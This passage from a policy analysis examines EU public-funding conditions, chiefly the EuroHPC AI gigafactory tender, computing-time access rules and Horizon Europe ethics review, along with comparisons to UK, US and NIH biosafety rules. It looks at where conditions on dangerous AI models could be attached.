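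None of these cuts was for a breach of DNSH, and no such cut is known. Bulgaria's cut was for a missing water law, not for a project that harmed the environment. A small deduction could have gone unnoticed in a long assessment, but a large one would probably have made the news in the country that lost the money.

The closest case, also in Romania, involved a milestone that required the government to sign contracts for efficient gas-fired plants supplying both electricity and district heating. The milestone also required selection criteria that ensured compliance with DNSH, so the rule was, unusually, a clear part of a payment condition. In June 2023 the Commission refused to accept this milestone and another on hydrogen production because Romania had not provided the necessary information. It withheld €53.4 million over the two milestones, according to Romania Insider's *EC closer to lifting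 suspension of Resilience payments of EUR 37 million*.

Romania sent more evidence in March 2024. The European Commission's *Positive preliminary assessment of the satisfactory fulfilment of milestone 133* (2024) records that the contracts with the cities of Constanța and Arad limited emissions to 250 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour over the plants' economic life, required an efficiency of at least 88% and provided for up to 20% hydrogen. Romania had also closed 2,025 megawatts of coal and lignite plants, far more than the new gas capacity. The Commission accepted the milestone, which allowed the payment of €37.2 million, but still rejected the hydrogen milestone.

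This is hard to call a DNSH sanction, because the Commission's stated reason was missing information and there are more ordinary explanations than environmental harm. The ministry signed the Arad contract in January 2023, a month after it had asked for the money, and payments under the Constanța contract depended on clearing a legal claim on the land. But the case shows that officials checked specific DNSH limits when a milestone required it. They checked them in the contracts because the milestone was due long before the plants were. Together the two plants would have 83 of the 300 megawatts of electrical capacity that Romania had to have running by mid-2026. Their lifetime CO2 emissions will be known only after the RRF has closed.

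The absence of DNSH cuts could mean that the rule worked. Governments dropped many controversial projects during negotiations, so there may have been fewer breaches to punish. It could also mean that nobody was able to detect the breaches. The audits strongly support the second explanation for measures whose safeguards never became milestones, but the evidence is inconclusive for the others.

### What an auditor would have needed

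Paying for results instead of costs is a sound principle, despite these problems. A funder that pays only when a measured harm stays below a limit has a better safeguard than one that reimburses receipts, because a project can ruin a wetland and still have perfect invoices. The European Court of Auditors praised a Slovak scheme for industry whose target was an actual reduction in CO2 emissions.

But most RRF results came too early or measured something else. Governments earned many of the first payments for preparatory steps, such as approving a call for projects, before there was any building to inspect. If a project was never finished or missed its last milestone, the Commission could withhold money that was still due. The RRF Regulation let it recover earlier payments only if the government had reversed the milestones they were made for or supplied incorrect evidence.

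The Commission also gave up most of the information that a funder gets when it reimburses costs. The auditors recommended that it report actual spending in the RRF's main policy areas, but it refused. It argues that the RRF Regulation gives it no legal basis to request actual costs for each measure, while the European Court of Auditors considers the Regulation unclear on this point. Much of the information existed anyway, because the governments the auditors sampled generally reimbursed their recipients' costs. Invoices could show that nobody bought the recycling pumps, though not whether the server floor was high enough.

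To check the data centre's water use, an auditor would have needed a figure on the original form (such as 88 million litres a year), a milestone that made this figure a limit, and a contract that gave inspectors access to the water meter. Someone would then have had to read the meter after a full summer of operation, while the Commission still owed the government money.

The last of these was the hardest for the RRF to provide. It was an emergency fund with a fixed closing date, and governments were under pressure to spend quickly, but a building can do harm for decades. A funder that releases computing time in stages has a much shorter wait, because a laboratory can test a model during training.

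## The conditions in the AI gigafactory tender

EuroHPC plans to pay for the AI gigafactories in stages, which would let it stop paying when something goes wrong. The conditions are spread over three documents. Article 12b, which the Council added to the EuroHPC Regulation in January 2026, sets the legal frame. The tender specifications of July 2026 explain how EuroHPC will choose the winners. The winners then sign a framework contract based on a model in Annex 3, whose terms every bidder accepts by submitting a tender.

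Many of the conditions are strict. They cover who owns a site, where its data are, how many chips it has and whether the business is viable. But neither Article 12b nor the body of the specifications includes DNSH or any test of the harm that a model trained on the site could do.

### What the public money buys

The Council of the European Union let EuroHPC support a site, within the 17% cap, by either owning part of the machine for at least five years or committing to buy access time. EuroHPC chose to buy time, which Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes as guaranteed demand. This probably weakens the funders' position a little, because an owner can usually set rules for its own equipment, while a customer has only the rights in its contract.

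The public pays nothing until a site works. After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to install the first chips and pass a technical audit. Payments then start and continue for five years at a price that the two sides have agreed in advance. The sums depend on the lot and the phase:

| | Lot 1 (moderate) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase one (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
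| Minimum size in phase two (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site in phase two, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| EU money plus equal national money, both phases | up to €1 billion | up to €2 billion |

EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion of investment. On that estimate, the public money for phase one would cover only 4% to 5% of a moderate site and 8% to 10% of a large one. If phase two goes ahead in full, the public share of a moderate site would rise to 20% to 25%.

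The 17% cap limits EU funding for a large site because it is calculated only on computing infrastructure, not on the building or running costs. To collect the full €1 billion from the EU, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure, which is more than the estimated cost of an entire site. On a €5 billion site, the EU and the countries matching it could pay at most €1.7 billion, or 34%, and only if the whole €5 billion went on computing infrastructure.

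The cap can also reduce EU funding in phase one. EuroHPC counts one NVIDIA Rubin chip as 7.27 H100s, so a consortium could reach the minimum of 25,000 H100 equivalents with about 3,440 Rubin chips. If its first batch of equipment cost €300 million, the EU would pay €51 million instead of €100 million.

The funders have only modest leverage at the start. For a moderate site, they would together pay up to €40 million a year and get computing time in return. A consortium that has raised billions privately could probably do without that money if it found the conditions too burdensome. Its lenders might disagree, since a public customer with a five-year contract makes a new business easier to finance.

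Phase two offers more leverage. It accounts for €4 billion of the €5 billion that the EU may spend. This money depends on the next EU budget and on legislators setting up a successor to EuroHPC. EuroHPC JU made the later stages conditional on each consortium meeting its contractual objectives and obligations. If one of those obligations concerned safety, the operator of a moderate site would risk losing up to €800 million of EU and national money by ignoring it. The Commission could no longer make such a threat at the end of the RRF.

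But an operator may not take the threat seriously until the money exists. EuroHPC also plans to sign the phase-two contracts as soon as funds become available, which could be before some sites have opened. It would then have no record of how those sites' operators treat their obligations.

### Where each condition applies

EuroHPC uses all three kinds of condition, and some requirements appear as more than one kind:

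| Requirement | Kind of condition |
|---|---|
| EU owners control the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium | Eligibility condition, then contract term |
| The site is in an EU country that takes part in EuroHPC | Eligibility condition, then contract term |
| Consortium members and named subcontractors come from eligible countries, which include all OECD members | Eligibility condition, then contract term |
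| The host government has promised its share of the money | Eligibility condition |
| The site will have the minimum number of chips in both phases | Eligibility condition, then contract term |
| No bankruptcy, unpaid taxes, fraud, corruption or grave professional misconduct | Eligibility condition |
| Turnover above €200 million a year, and experience of building, running and selling time on a data centre | Eligibility condition |
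| Quality of the work plan, site, power supply, supply chain, consortium and computing performance | Award criteria with minimum scores |
| Security and trustworthiness | Award criterion with a minimum score |
| Sustainability and energy efficiency | Award criterion with a minimum score |
| Benefit to Europe's AI sector and its technological independence | Award criteria with minimum scores |
| Financing and business model | Award criteria with minimum scores |
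| Extra chips, range of services, price | Award criteria |
| Screening of users | Award criterion and contract term |
| Public approval of sensitive access agreements and changes of ownership | Contract term |
| Service levels, safeguards against conflicts of interest, yearly audit report | Contract terms |

Most of the pass-or-fail conditions concern facts that an official can look up, such as ownership and location. The conditions on experience are not demanding. A bidder must have built and run one data centre of 5 megawatts, although even a moderate gigafactory should reach 120 megawatts in phase two. None of the pass-or-fail conditions requires experience in testing AI models.

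EuroHPC already rejects bidders guilty of grave professional misconduct, which can include breaking the law intentionally or through gross negligence. The rule also covers consortium members and named subcontractors, so a company that had committed a serious breach of AI law might be excluded. But exclusion normally requires a final court judgment or a final decision by an authority, which can take years, and a bidder can argue that it has since fixed the problem. The rule does not cover the site's customers, who would train most of the models.

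The minimum scores make some award criteria work partly like eligibility conditions. EuroHPC rejects any bidder that scores below 9 of the 15 points for security and trustworthiness, whatever its other scores. Under a rule like this, laboratory A in the protein example could not have won without a testing plan.

However, the minimum applies to the criterion as a whole, which also covers user support, the location of technical staff and data protection. EuroHPC does not say how it divides the 15 points. A bidder with certified data security and an excellent help desk might reach 9 points even with a poor system for screening users.

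### What security and trustworthiness are worth

EuroHPC scores each bid in two parts. Part 1 gives 40% of its weight to technical quality, 20% to the likely impact on Europe and 40% to finance. The final score then gives a weight of 50% to Part 1, 25% to the site's scale and services, and 25% to price. Each step shrinks the value of the technical points:

| | Security and trustworthiness | Sustainability |
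|---|---|---|
| Technical points available | 15 | 10 |
| Minimum | 9 | 5 |
| Value in Part 1 (out of 100) | 6 | 4 |
| Value in the final score (out of 100) | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two consortia bid for a moderate site and are equal except on security and trustworthiness, where consortium A gets all 15 points and consortium B barely passes with 9. A's lead of 6 technical points becomes 2.4 points in Part 1 and 1.2 in the final score.

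B can cancel this lead by adding 6,000 H100-equivalents (about 825 Rubin chips) to its phase-one site, as long as the total stays within 50,000, because capacity above that earns nothing in that phase. B could also cancel it by charging about 5% less than A for public computing time. Once a bidder has reached the minimum, it will usually get better value from adding chips or offering discounts than from improving security.

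Bidders can earn some credit for AI safety under scale and services, where up to 25 of the 100 points go to ready-to-use AI services. These include safety compliance tools, ways to audit a system against the EU's AI Act, and "guardrails", which typically filter what users ask of a model and what it produces. EuroHPC JU does not say how many of the 25 points these tools can earn. If evaluators gave the tools half, that would add about 3 points to the final score, as much as the whole criterion for security and trustworthiness.

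But these are products that the operator offers to public users. They may stop a hospital's chatbot from giving dangerous advice, but a laboratory that trains its own model on the same chips does not have to use them.

### Numbers for electricity but not for safety

EuroHPC gives evaluators a detailed guide for sustainability, with a weight for each element. It also has a "good" grade between the first two grades shown here:

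| Element | Weight | Excellent | Acceptable | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness | 25% | 1.10 or less | 1.15 to 1.25 | above 1.25 |
| Share of renewable energy | 20% | 100%, matched hour by hour | 50% to 79% | below 50% |
| Water usage effectiveness | 15% | 0.20 or less | water cooling with steps to limit the impact | high use of drinking water |
| Power purchase agreements | 15% | signed for several years and adding new supply | memoranda of understanding only | none |
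| Cooling and reuse of heat | 15% | liquid cooling and a reuse factor above 0.20 | basic separation of hot and cold air | no plan |
| Flexibility towards the power grid | 10% | responds to grid demand, moves work to other hours and stores power | minimal | none |

Water usage effectiveness is the number of litres a site uses for each kilowatt-hour that reaches its computers. The digital ministry's data centre in the RRF example had a power ratio of 1.3 and used one litre per kilowatt-hour. Under this guide, it would rate poor on power and at best acceptable on water. On the RRF form, the ministry could call the water use insignificant without giving a figure. The guide supplies much of what the European Court of Auditors found missing from those forms. Its top grade for power is also stricter than the 1.15 the Commission proposed for class A in its draft rating scheme.

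These numbers still only affect a bid's score. Power usage effectiveness accounts for a quarter of the sustainability points, so it is worth at most half a point in the final score. A site with 120 megawatts of computers would use about 158 gigawatt-hours more each year at a ratio of 1.25 than at 1.10. That is more than the ministry's entire data centre would use, yet a consortium could make up for the lost points with a slightly lower price. The tender, like the rating scheme, sets no limit on a site's total electricity use.

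The guide for security and trustworthiness has no such scale. Evaluators look for an information security certificate (ISO/IEC 27001) or a dated plan to get one, a plan to adopt encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and separate environments for sensitive work. Much of the criterion is meant to keep foreign governments away from European data. It can do this only partly, because the chips remain American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

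The tender's closest thing to a rule about the models is a requirement that bidders comply with the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties fall on companies that develop or use AI systems rather than on those that rent out computers, so an operator could comply easily unless it offered its own models. EuroHPC also requires a general promise to obey environmental law, which is similarly weaker than DNSH.

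EuroHPC even encourages some risky work. It wants the sites to support projects with both civilian and military uses, and bidders can earn credit for being able to host them securely. The extra security protects such a project from spies and saboteurs, but does not prevent harm that the project itself might cause. If a laboratory trained a model to find flaws in power station software, the operator would have to guard the model well, but nobody would have to ask what the laboratory planned to do with it.

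EuroHPC could write a scoring guide for safety like the one for sustainability. It could ask what percentage of large training runs the operator will check for dangerous capabilities, or how many hours the operator needs to suspend an account after a credible report of misuse. Evaluators could compare the answers, and EuroHPC could later check whether the operator had kept its promises. These figures would measure the operator's procedures rather than the danger of any model, because EuroHPC has to score bids before any customer has trained a model.

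### Screening, approval and yearly audits

Three of the conditions come closest to a safety condition, although the Council and EuroHPC wrote them to protect Europe's strategic interests.

An operator has to screen everyone who requests access to its site. EuroHPC JU applies this duty to the whole site "without exception", including the capacity that large commercial customers rent and resell. This matters because private customers will probably use about two-thirds of the computing time or more. For example, if an American cloud company rents 20,000 chips and sells time on them, the screening has to cover its clients too.

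Bidders design the user screening themselves. EuroHPC singles out only entities from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The screening therefore deals mainly with who the users are, and the specifications do not require an operator to ask what a user wants to train.

**Approval by the public governance body.** Each site has a public governance body, made up of representatives of the Commission and the countries that fund it. Under Article 12b, the operator needs this body's approval before it can:

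- sign an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU that might raise the concerns above
- make substantial changes to the site's ownership, control or finances, or move critical assets out of the EU
- significantly change the strategic purpose of the site

Article I.18 of the framework contract is the basis for the first of these approvals. This approval is the funders' strongest power over users, because a refusal stops the agreement. But the funders rely largely on the operator to notice and report a customer who might raise concerns, and the operator earns money from that customer.

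The governance body could probably use this power on safety grounds in some cases. A foreign company's plan to train a model to design viruses would be a plausible security concern, but a French start-up with the same plan would not need approval. The governance body can monitor who all users are and how the operator screens them, and it can suggest additional measures, but the specifications do not oblige the operator to adopt them.

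The Council requires operators to submit an audit report by 31 January each year, with data on how users spent the EU's access time in the previous year. The EU's hours will be at most about 17% of the total, so the data leave out most of what happens on the machine. If a laboratory trained a model in February 2029, its hours might not appear in the data until January 2030, long after it could have released the model.

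The tender also includes two technical audits, one before the first payments and one when the site expands for phase two. They are meant to check that the chips and services are ready. EuroHPC could add a check of the screening system to them fairly cheaply, and the first audit would be a good time for it because the operator would not yet have received any money.

#### What anchor customers are exempt from

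EuroHPC expects operators to rely at first on a few large buyers, such as global cloud companies, to make the sites viable. Public bodies that buy computing time are also anchor customers, but these companies get special treatment. They may keep operational autonomy over the capacity they rent and the services they sell, and they manage the data in their own part of the machine. They may also be exempt from the sovereignty rules, which are meant to keep a site and its data under European control.

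Anchor customers' end users must also be screened, but the anchor customers' autonomy could make this difficult. An operator that cannot see a cloud company's customer records would probably have to accept the company's assurance that it had checked its clients. The Czech authorities relied on similar declarations when they awarded their district heating grants. EuroHPC JU expects bidders to explain their screening system, so evaluators could at least ask how it would work inside an anchor customer's share. A large part of the training on a gigafactory could happen in these shares, especially in the early years.

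### Where a safety condition could fit

The screening duty is the best place for a safety condition because it applies to all of a site's capacity, including the part anchor customers control, and the operator carries it out before computing starts. The approval power could serve as the sanction. For example, an operator could ask every customer with a large booking what it plans to train and which safety tests it will run, and the public governance body could decide the doubtful cases.

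Operators can see how many chips a customer books and for how long without reading its data, so the size of a booking would be a practical trigger for these questions. The rule would barely affect a start-up that uses 50 chips to improve a translation model. But a size threshold would miss small, dangerous projects, so the operator would also have to ask every user about sensitive subjects such as biology.

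Officials will know in advance about some large training runs that use public computing time, because operators have to try to provide a single undivided block of capacity for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, when the public authorities request it. The funders could attach a safety condition to such a request without changing how the rest of the site works.

Several parts of a binding condition are missing:

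- **A definition of harm.** Screening for "strategic interests" tells an operator nothing about which capabilities are too dangerous.
- **A test with a result that counts as failing.** Otherwise, the operator can only collect its customers' promises.
- **A duty on the customer.** The operator signs the contract with EuroHPC, so it would have to put the condition into its agreements with customers, and anchor customers would have to do the same with their clients.
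- **People who can judge the answers.** EuroHPC will use five to seven technical experts and three to six financial experts to evaluate bids. The public governance body consists of government representatives, who may know little about testing AI models.
- **A power to stop the work.** The public governance body can refuse an access agreement before it starts, but it has no explicit power to suspend a customer whose model fails a test halfway through training.

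The Council left some room for these additions. Under Article 12b, the agreement with the operator must allow the EU "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the site to protect its strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. This clause is not limited to foreign customers, and dangerous models would seem to fall under "security". An operator could object that the approval rules expressly leave it free to manage the site. This objection has some force if a public body reviews every training run, because it would then be doing part of the operator's job, but it is weaker if the condition applies to a few very large or sensitive projects.

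### The state of the bidding

On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the tender deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, because a bid can run to 300 pages and few companies would submit one three weeks early.

On 5 November, EuroHPC kept the 3 December deadline for large sites but extended the deadline for moderate sites to 4 February 2027. It also announced that, for technical reasons, it would disregard all tenders in its system, including any already submitted. Bidders have to submit again through new links, so there were no valid bids as of 5 November.

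The official reason for the extra time was national budgets. A bid is ineligible unless the host country has promised its share of the money. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders' questions, a country that had not yet adopted its 2026 budget could make a provisional promise but had to confirm it six weeks before the deadline, which meant 1 October under the original deadline. If the same rule applies to the new deadline for moderate sites, governments have until 24 December.

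A host government could also ask a consortium for safety commitments before promising its money, since the consortium could not bid in that country without the promise. But governments competing to host a site have little reason to do this, because a consortium could move to a less demanding neighbour.

The number of bids will affect how much EuroHPC can ask for. It plans to keep a 12-month reserve list of good bids that narrowly lose, and it can extend the list by up to 12 more months. If the list held several strong consortia, EuroHPC could turn away a winner that rejected safety terms, but if it received only four bids for the four moderate sites, it would be under heavy pressure to sign.

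EuroHPC has said that the new deadlines do not affect the content of the call documents. Unless it reissues those documents, the winners will sign the first contracts without a test for harm from the models. The phase-two contracts are a better opportunity to add one, if procurement law allows EuroHPC to add conditions to them.

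## Conditions on computing time and research grants

A safety condition on a gigafactory operator affects the people who train models only if the operator passes it on. Public funders can also set conditions for those people directly, because anyone who wants a research grant or free hours on a public supercomputer has to apply and accept terms. Since 2024, EU law has limited time on EuroHPC's AI machines to projects that develop "trustworthy and ethical" AI, but it defines neither word.

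### How a project gets computing time

EuroHPC has several routes to its machines, and the larger allocations generally get more scrutiny:

| Route | Users | Size | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms, start-ups and beginners | Small tests | First come, first served, with access in two working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups | Under 50,000 GPU hours | Rolling assessment |
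| Large Scale | Industry | Over 50,000 GPU hours, for up to a year | Two cut-off dates a month |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects | Six-month allocation | Peer review, with access within a month of the cut-off |
| Extreme Scale | Projects that need exceptionally large resources | Twelve-month allocation | Peer review lasting about six months |

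A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so 50,000 GPU hours is equivalent to 50 chips running for about six weeks. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes the three industrial routes, and its *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) offers start-ups access "without extensive procedures". This is sensible for a company trying out a translation tool, but it also means that a small project to design toxins would get the least scrutiny.

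EuroHPC JU (2024) set out the procedure for an earlier call for AI projects. An office first checked that the forms were complete. The centre that runs the supercomputer then checked whether the project would work on it. Two independent experts scored the proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the work plan. A project needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total. Those that passed got computing hours in order of arrival until the hours ran out.

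None of the criteria concerned harm. In the earlier example, the protein laboratory with better science and no testing plan would have passed easily, and the other laboratory would have received no credit for its careful plan. A harm check would not have needed many staff, because the hours available in that call were enough for only 27 projects across six machines at the fixed allocation sizes.

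The winners had to credit EuroHPC in their publications, hand in a final report within three months and let EuroHPC publish it a year after the allocation ended. They also promised not to use the results for military purposes. EuroHPC could disqualify all members of a research group from future calls if the group didn't hand in its report, but the call included no way to check the promise about military use and no penalty for breaking it.

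The promise about military use is a useful precedent because it covered what users did with their results after the computing was over, as a safety condition would also have to. The promise may not last. The 2021 regulation (EUR-Lex) required EuroHPC to focus on civilian applications, but the Council of the European Union removed that wording in January 2026.

According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, AI factory users generally commit to crediting the machine, helping with publicity events and writing a report, though individual calls can add other commitments. Neither the FAQs nor the 2024 call details include a declaration about ethics or compliance with the AI Act.

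### A test without a definition

The eligibility rule grew out of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's promise in September 2023 to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups. At the time, start-ups were supposed to qualify by committing to the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary principles, according to Digital Watch's *EU expands supercomputer access to ethical and responsible AI startups*. The condition would have been weak, but officials could at least have checked whether a company had signed.

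*Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) replaced this idea with a broader one. Proposals for AI-optimised machines, and for older machines upgraded for AI, are eligible only if they aim to develop trustworthy and ethical AI "in line with Union values". Formally, this is as strict as the "do no significant harm" rule, because an ineligible project is rejected whatever its scientific merit.

The European Parliament wanted a way to apply the eligibility condition. According to its *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), members voted by 525 to 32 to base the access criteria on "Ethics by Design", the Commission's guidance on building ethical requirements into AI from the start. They also wanted support from the experts who review the ethics of Horizon Europe grants. The Council, which only had to consult Parliament on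 this law, kept the eligibility sentence but left out both the guidance and the reviewers.

EuroHPC's condition therefore carries a consequence, but the law, at least, does not define the condition or provide for checking it. EuroHPC's call pages mention the subject only in passing. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications* (2025) describes the aim as supporting "ethical artificial intelligence", and EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) promises "a focus on ethical" AI. Both list the same three scoring criteria as before. The RRF's form was easy to fill in badly, but it at least required a ministry to write something about each kind of harm.

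The rule could still be useful. EuroHPC's Governing Board, which consists of the Commission and the participating countries, defines the special access conditions for these machines. It could decide, probably without needing a new law, that a model is not trustworthy if the developer refuses to test it for certain dangerous capabilities. It would be hard to argue that a model that helps people make toxins is in line with Union values, though an applicant could object that "ethical" has more to do with discrimination and privacy than with toxins.

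The condition might not cover everyone who uses the machine. The Board sets access conditions for the EU's share of the hours, which can't exceed half on these machines. The host country allocates the rest, and a national agency could reasonably read the eligibility sentence as applying only to the EU's share. A laboratory that the EU had rejected could then apply to the national agency for hours on the same computer.

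### The EU's hours on the gigafactories

The eligibility rule probably doesn't apply to the gigafactories. The Council wrote it for AI-optimised supercomputers, most of which EuroHPC owns or co-owns, and gave the gigafactories separate access rules in Article 12b, which do not contain the words "trustworthy and ethical". If this reading is right, Europe has a stricter condition for its smaller AI machines than for the ones meant to train frontier models.

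The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) proposed softer wording, including a recital under which gigafactories should promote products that reflect the EU's ethical and legal principles. Recitals explain a law but are not binding. It also proposed that the law mention new risks to society from frontier models and require EuroHPC to report each year how many new large models European developers had produced. The Council's final text includes none of these proposals, so no one is required to count the models.

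The Council did give the Governing Board broad power over the EU's hours. Under Article 12b(14), the Board determines the conditions of access and can write specific rules for strategic projects and for projects related to security. Article 12b(15) then sets some limits:

- Users must be in an EU country or in a country associated with one of three EU funding programmes.
- Access must be free for public bodies, for the private innovation work of small and growing firms, and for companies' research under certain EU grants.
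- The Board must reserve some capacity for EU-funded research and give it priority.

Article 12b(16) adds that the Board must monitor how the hours are shared among types of user and correct any serious imbalance.

None of this prevents a safety condition. An applicant would have a weak case for arguing that the Board's duty to ensure access for the groups on the list stops it from turning them away on other grounds. There will not be enough computing hours for everyone, and EuroHPC already rejects projects that score badly.

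A condition passes only if the EU and at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of all participating states' population, vote for it. The Commission, which votes for the EU, can therefore block a condition but cannot impose one alone. Governments that hope to attract developers to their own gigafactory may well vote against conditions. Judging by their titles, none of the decisions on EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page between late July and 23 November 2026 concerns access conditions for gigafactories, but the Board still has time to write some before the first sites open.

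The Board also has some experience of judging large users individually. When Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a digital model of the planet, asked for a special allocation, the head of EuroHPC assessed whether the request was relevant, and the Commission gave an opinion on whether it was strategic. After a technical assessment, the Board decided on the request and attached conditions, according to a 2024 decision by EuroHPC JU. EuroHPC could review very large training runs in the same way. The Board already approves the list of Extreme Scale projects, so it could add a safety check to that decision.

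The free computing hours for open frontier models most need a safety condition. Under Article 12b(11), developers who win these hours in a competition must make their models widely available. The Council did not define "open" and, read literally, did not require developers to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer could arguably comply by running the model on its own servers and giving European users access, which would let it withdraw the model if something went wrong.

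Many people will resist this reading, because researchers usually want weights they can study and modify, and companies want models that nobody can take away from them. EuroHPC has accepted a compromise before, when it expected the winners of a competition for large AI models either to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings, according to IEU Monitoring. A similar choice would let a developer whose model failed a safety test publish its findings and keep the weights private. EuroHPC would have to put this in the competition rules, because a winner with a contractual duty to release its model could hardly withhold it later.

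### British and American terms

The UK's contract is more detailed than EuroHPC's 2024 call. The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers and smaller companies time on two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, anyone who logs on to Isambard-AI enters a contract on behalf of their institution.

Isambard-AI's terms require users to comply with the EU's AI Act where it is relevant, with any British AI laws and with the guidance made under these laws. Users must also run any AI in accordance with "governmental guidance". Guidance is normally voluntary, but this clause makes following it a contractual duty, so the British government could in principle create a safety condition for Isambard-AI by publishing guidance. However, the terms refer users to the Office for AI for details, and the government folded that office into a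 ministry in 2024, so it isn't clear how closely anyone is following this clause.

The university can also enforce its terms. Users guarantee that their answers in any due diligence check are accurate, and must provide information about their data and results if the university reasonably requests it to verify compliance. The university can suspend a project that seems to be breaking the terms, halt a running program to protect its own legitimate interests, and close an account whose use poses a security risk "to the System or any third party". The gigafactories' public governance bodies have no explicit powers like these.

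Bristol has not defined a dangerous model. It bans illegal and "immoral" uses, such as fraud and terrorism, and sending malicious software. These clauses cover what a user does on the machine. A laboratory that trained a protein model with dangerous capabilities for a legitimate medical purpose would not obviously have broken any of them.

The terms also push users to publish. Work on Isambard-AI can't be for private gain, and its results must be freely available for wider benefit. EuroHPC expects most users other than small firms to practise open science. This is a good rule for nearly all publicly funded research, but a laboratory that discovered a harmful capability in its model would have a duty to share its results and no clear permission to withhold them. A safety condition would need an explicit exception for such findings.

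Other British conditions concern national benefit. According to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The British government's call for projects, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), listed AI for defence and national security among its priorities, while EuroHPC's users in 2024 had to promise to keep their results out of military use.

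The American programme is looser. The National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024, with computing time and other services from federal agencies and private companies. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply for an allocation and accept the provider's terms. A researcher with credits for a commercial AI model must therefore follow that company's usage policy, which may be stricter on weapons or hacking than any government requirement. The public funder then relies on safety rules that the company can change.

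In 2023, members of Congress proposed firmer conditions in the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the programme permanent. It would have made the programme's managers set requirements for safety, ethics and trustworthiness, with a review of applications and a process for checking compliance. The EuroHPC law has the eligibility rule but no such review or compliance process.

### What Horizon Europe already requires

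Researchers who apply to Horizon Europe face several conditions related to harm. Some can stop a project, while others barely affect it:

| Condition | Kind of condition | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Banned research areas | Pass or fail | No funding |
| Ethics review | Pass or fail, often followed by contract terms | Rejection, or extra duties in the grant agreement |
| Security questions, including misuse | Review, possibly followed by contract terms | Extra duties or, in serious cases, no funding |
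| Technical robustness of AI | Part of a scored criterion | Lower score |
| DNSH | Usually not scored | Usually nothing |

Article 18 of the 2021 Horizon Europe Regulation bans funding for research that aims to clone humans for reproduction, make heritable changes to the human genome (except in cancer treatment of the reproductive organs) or create human embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells. All three bans are defined by what researchers are trying to do, so reviewers can usually recognise banned work in a proposal. None concerns AI. Legislators could add a ban on work that aims to build, say, a model for designing pathogens, but this would miss the more common worry, which is that a model gains such an ability as a side effect.

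The ethics review goes further. Applicants fill in a self-assessment of foreseeable ethical issues, which includes a section on AI. Experts then screen the proposals in line for funding and send the complex ones to a fuller assessment. They can clear a project, clear it with requirements, ask for a second assessment or refuse clearance. The Commission can also order checks during the project, and reduce or end the grant if the researchers break their ethical obligations.

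Any requirements from this review go into the grant agreement, usually as documents that the researchers must deliver by a set date. This avoids the problem the recovery fund had with promises that never became payment conditions. If an ethics panel tells the protein laboratory to write a plan for handling dangerous designs, the laboratory is contractually bound to write it.

Panels seem to reject few projects outright, and they usually deal with a problem by adding requirements. It is hard to judge from this how strict the review is, because applicants may have dropped doubtful ideas before applying, as governments did with some of their recovery projects, or panels may be reluctant to reject good science. The share of projects that received requirements, and how often researchers failed to meet them, would be better evidence of strictness than the number of refusals.

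The security section of the application is closer to the concerns of AI safety. Applicants must say whether their project's results could be misused, such as for crime or terrorism, or could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A laboratory training a protein model would have to consider its answer carefully. But like the RRF's form, this section depends on the applicant's honesty and foresight.

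Applicants who use or develop AI must also show that it is, or will become, technically robust in proportion to its risks. It should be accurate and reproducible, cope with its own failures and prevent unacceptable harm. The definition is decent, but the requirement is much weaker than it looks because experts assess it as part of the general score for scientific excellence. A panel that gave a project 4.5 out of 5 for its science could take off a whole point for an unconvincing answer on robustness, and the project would still clear the usual pass mark of 3.

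DNSH has the least force in research grants. The Commission expects research to avoid significant harm to the six environmental objectives, and applicants can explain how their methods do so. But evaluators do not score this unless a particular work programme tells them to, which has mainly happened at the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that funds start-ups. DNSH could block a national recovery plan, but for most researchers it is little more than advice. If "AI safety" were added to the grant rules as a similar principle for applicants to keep in mind, it would probably have as little effect.

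### How biology attached safety to research money

Public funding for biology has carried safety conditions since 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, first published its guidelines on recombinant DNA. Scientists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another and did not know how dangerous this might be. Institutions must follow the guidelines as a condition of NIH funding, not because of a general law.

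Researchers sort their experiments into tiers by what they plan to do. Many routine experiments are exempt, and some others require only that researchers notify the institution's biosafety committee when the work starts. Riskier work needs the committee's approval first. Cloning the gene for a toxin that can kill at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight also needs approval from NIH. So does giving a microbe a drug resistance that it would not acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control.

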